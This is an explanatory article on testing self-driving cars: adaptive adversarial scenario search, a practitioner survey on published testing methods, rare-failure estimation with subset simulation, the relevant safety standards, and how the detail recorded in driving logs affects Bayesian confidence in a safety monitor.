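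When the ship under test was changed to turn to port instead of starboard, one of the trained adversaries caused collisions in only 19 situations, down from 68. After more training on both versions, it caused collisions in 55. A tester who had reused the old adversary would have concluded that the ship had become much safer, but most of the apparent improvement arose because the adversary had not trained on the new version. To compare versions, testers therefore need a search that has adapted to each one.

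### What testers at a car company think of the research

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked people who test self-driving cars what they need and whether published methods provide it. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners at one car company proposed 12 questions, and five people rated them. The two highest-rated questions were how to test end-to-end driving systems and how to argue that the testing is complete. In an end-to-end system, one learned system replaces separate modules for perception and planning.

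Song and colleagues searched four databases, found 1,389 different papers and selected the 17 most relevant, which they presented to 21 practitioners in a workshop. Sixteen of the papers describe ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one addresses completeness, or how to decide when to stop looking for failures. The practitioners had given the two topics equal ratings.

The company already uses techniques similar to those in one of the papers, subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo. Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare events, such as coming within 10 m of another car, then within 5 m, then colliding. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are these events and Fₘ is the failure,

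P_fail = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces the samples for each stage by making small changes to scenarios that reached the previous stage. With six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, 6,000 runs could give a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million failure probability. Random testing would take a million runs on average to produce one failure.

The practitioners said that the number of scenario dimensions limits these methods. Even a simple traffic situation takes many numbers to describe, and they found it unclear which of these numbers the published studies include. They also objected that many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its tools can't freely alter. Several proposed methods, they said, chain together so many models that connecting them to existing tools would take a lot of engineering.

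They also doubted that some of the scenarios were realistic, questioning whether a camera would ever capture the pixel changes that one method adds to its images. But they considered an attack that prints a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt highly relevant, because the colour of clothing had already caused real systems to miss pedestrians partly or completely. They also valued a method that calculates the hardest situation a car could still handle, given its braking distance and acceleration, so a crash in that situation is the controller's fault.

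These are one company's reactions to short presentations, not results from trying the methods. The practitioners asked for a common framework for comparing the methods.

### What the safety standards ask for

Song and colleagues describe self-driving tests as lacking established processes and acceptance criteria. Manufacturers do have standards to follow, and Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, summarise the main ones:

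| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. It requires safety requirements and test evidence for individual software components, and confidence in the software tools used. |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault because the system isn't good enough at its task. It calls for verification and validation, including while the vehicles are in use. |
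| ISO/PAS 8800 | Guidance on safety arguments for AI components, extending the two standards above. |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | A structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim about an autonomous system. |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, such as a steering network misreading a faded lane marking. If a manufacturer uses simulated failures as evidence, the requirement for confidence in tools presumably also applies to the simulator.

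Salako and Muhammad do not say how many simulated tests would be enough under any of these standards. They cite Zhao and colleagues' argument that scenario testing needs a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop, estimating the remaining risk and making claims about how faithful a simulator is. The car company's testers had similar concerns, rating the credibility of simulation 4.2 out of 5 for importance, just below the two questions that Song and colleagues chose.

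### When a driving log omits the type of failure

Road records can help check a simulated failure rate, but they can be misleading if they leave out detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly, with probability P per decision, or by missing a danger, with probability Q, so its total failure probability is P + Q. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure occurred.

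In their example, an assessor is 90% confident before seeing any road data that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and believes that neither P nor Q is below 10⁻¹⁵. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs. Salako and Muhammad use whichever of them gives the least support to the safety claim, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. From their formulas, we can calculate how many decisions the assessor needs to see to be 95% confident that P + Q is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰:

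| What the log contains | Decisions needed in total |
|---|---|
| No failures | 8 billion |
| One failure of unknown type | 61 billion |
| One failure, recorded as a needless intervention | 142 billion |

Recording the type makes no difference until the monitor fails. After one failure, an assessor using the less detailed log would need fewer than half as many decisions to accept the monitor as an assessor using the detailed log.

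The difference comes from how unlikely the failure would be if the monitor were good. When the failure's type is unknown, its chance on one decision is P + Q, which is at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. When the log shows a needless intervention, the chance is P alone, which could be as low as 10⁻¹⁵ even if Q is much larger. A good monitor with P that low would be very unlikely to produce this record, so the record is stronger evidence against the monitor being good.

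If the assessor can justify a lower limit only for the total P + Q, a good monitor might have P = 0. One needless intervention would then reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and later successes would not restore it. This problem would not show up in the less detailed log. These figures are illustrative, not fleet data, and they depend heavily on lower limits that the assessor must defend.

Recording the type of failure is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and the car stops safely, nobody sees what would have happened without the braking. An analyst has to reconstruct that from the recorded data, and sometimes has to estimate how other drivers would have reacted. A count of failures on real roads can therefore depend partly on simulation.
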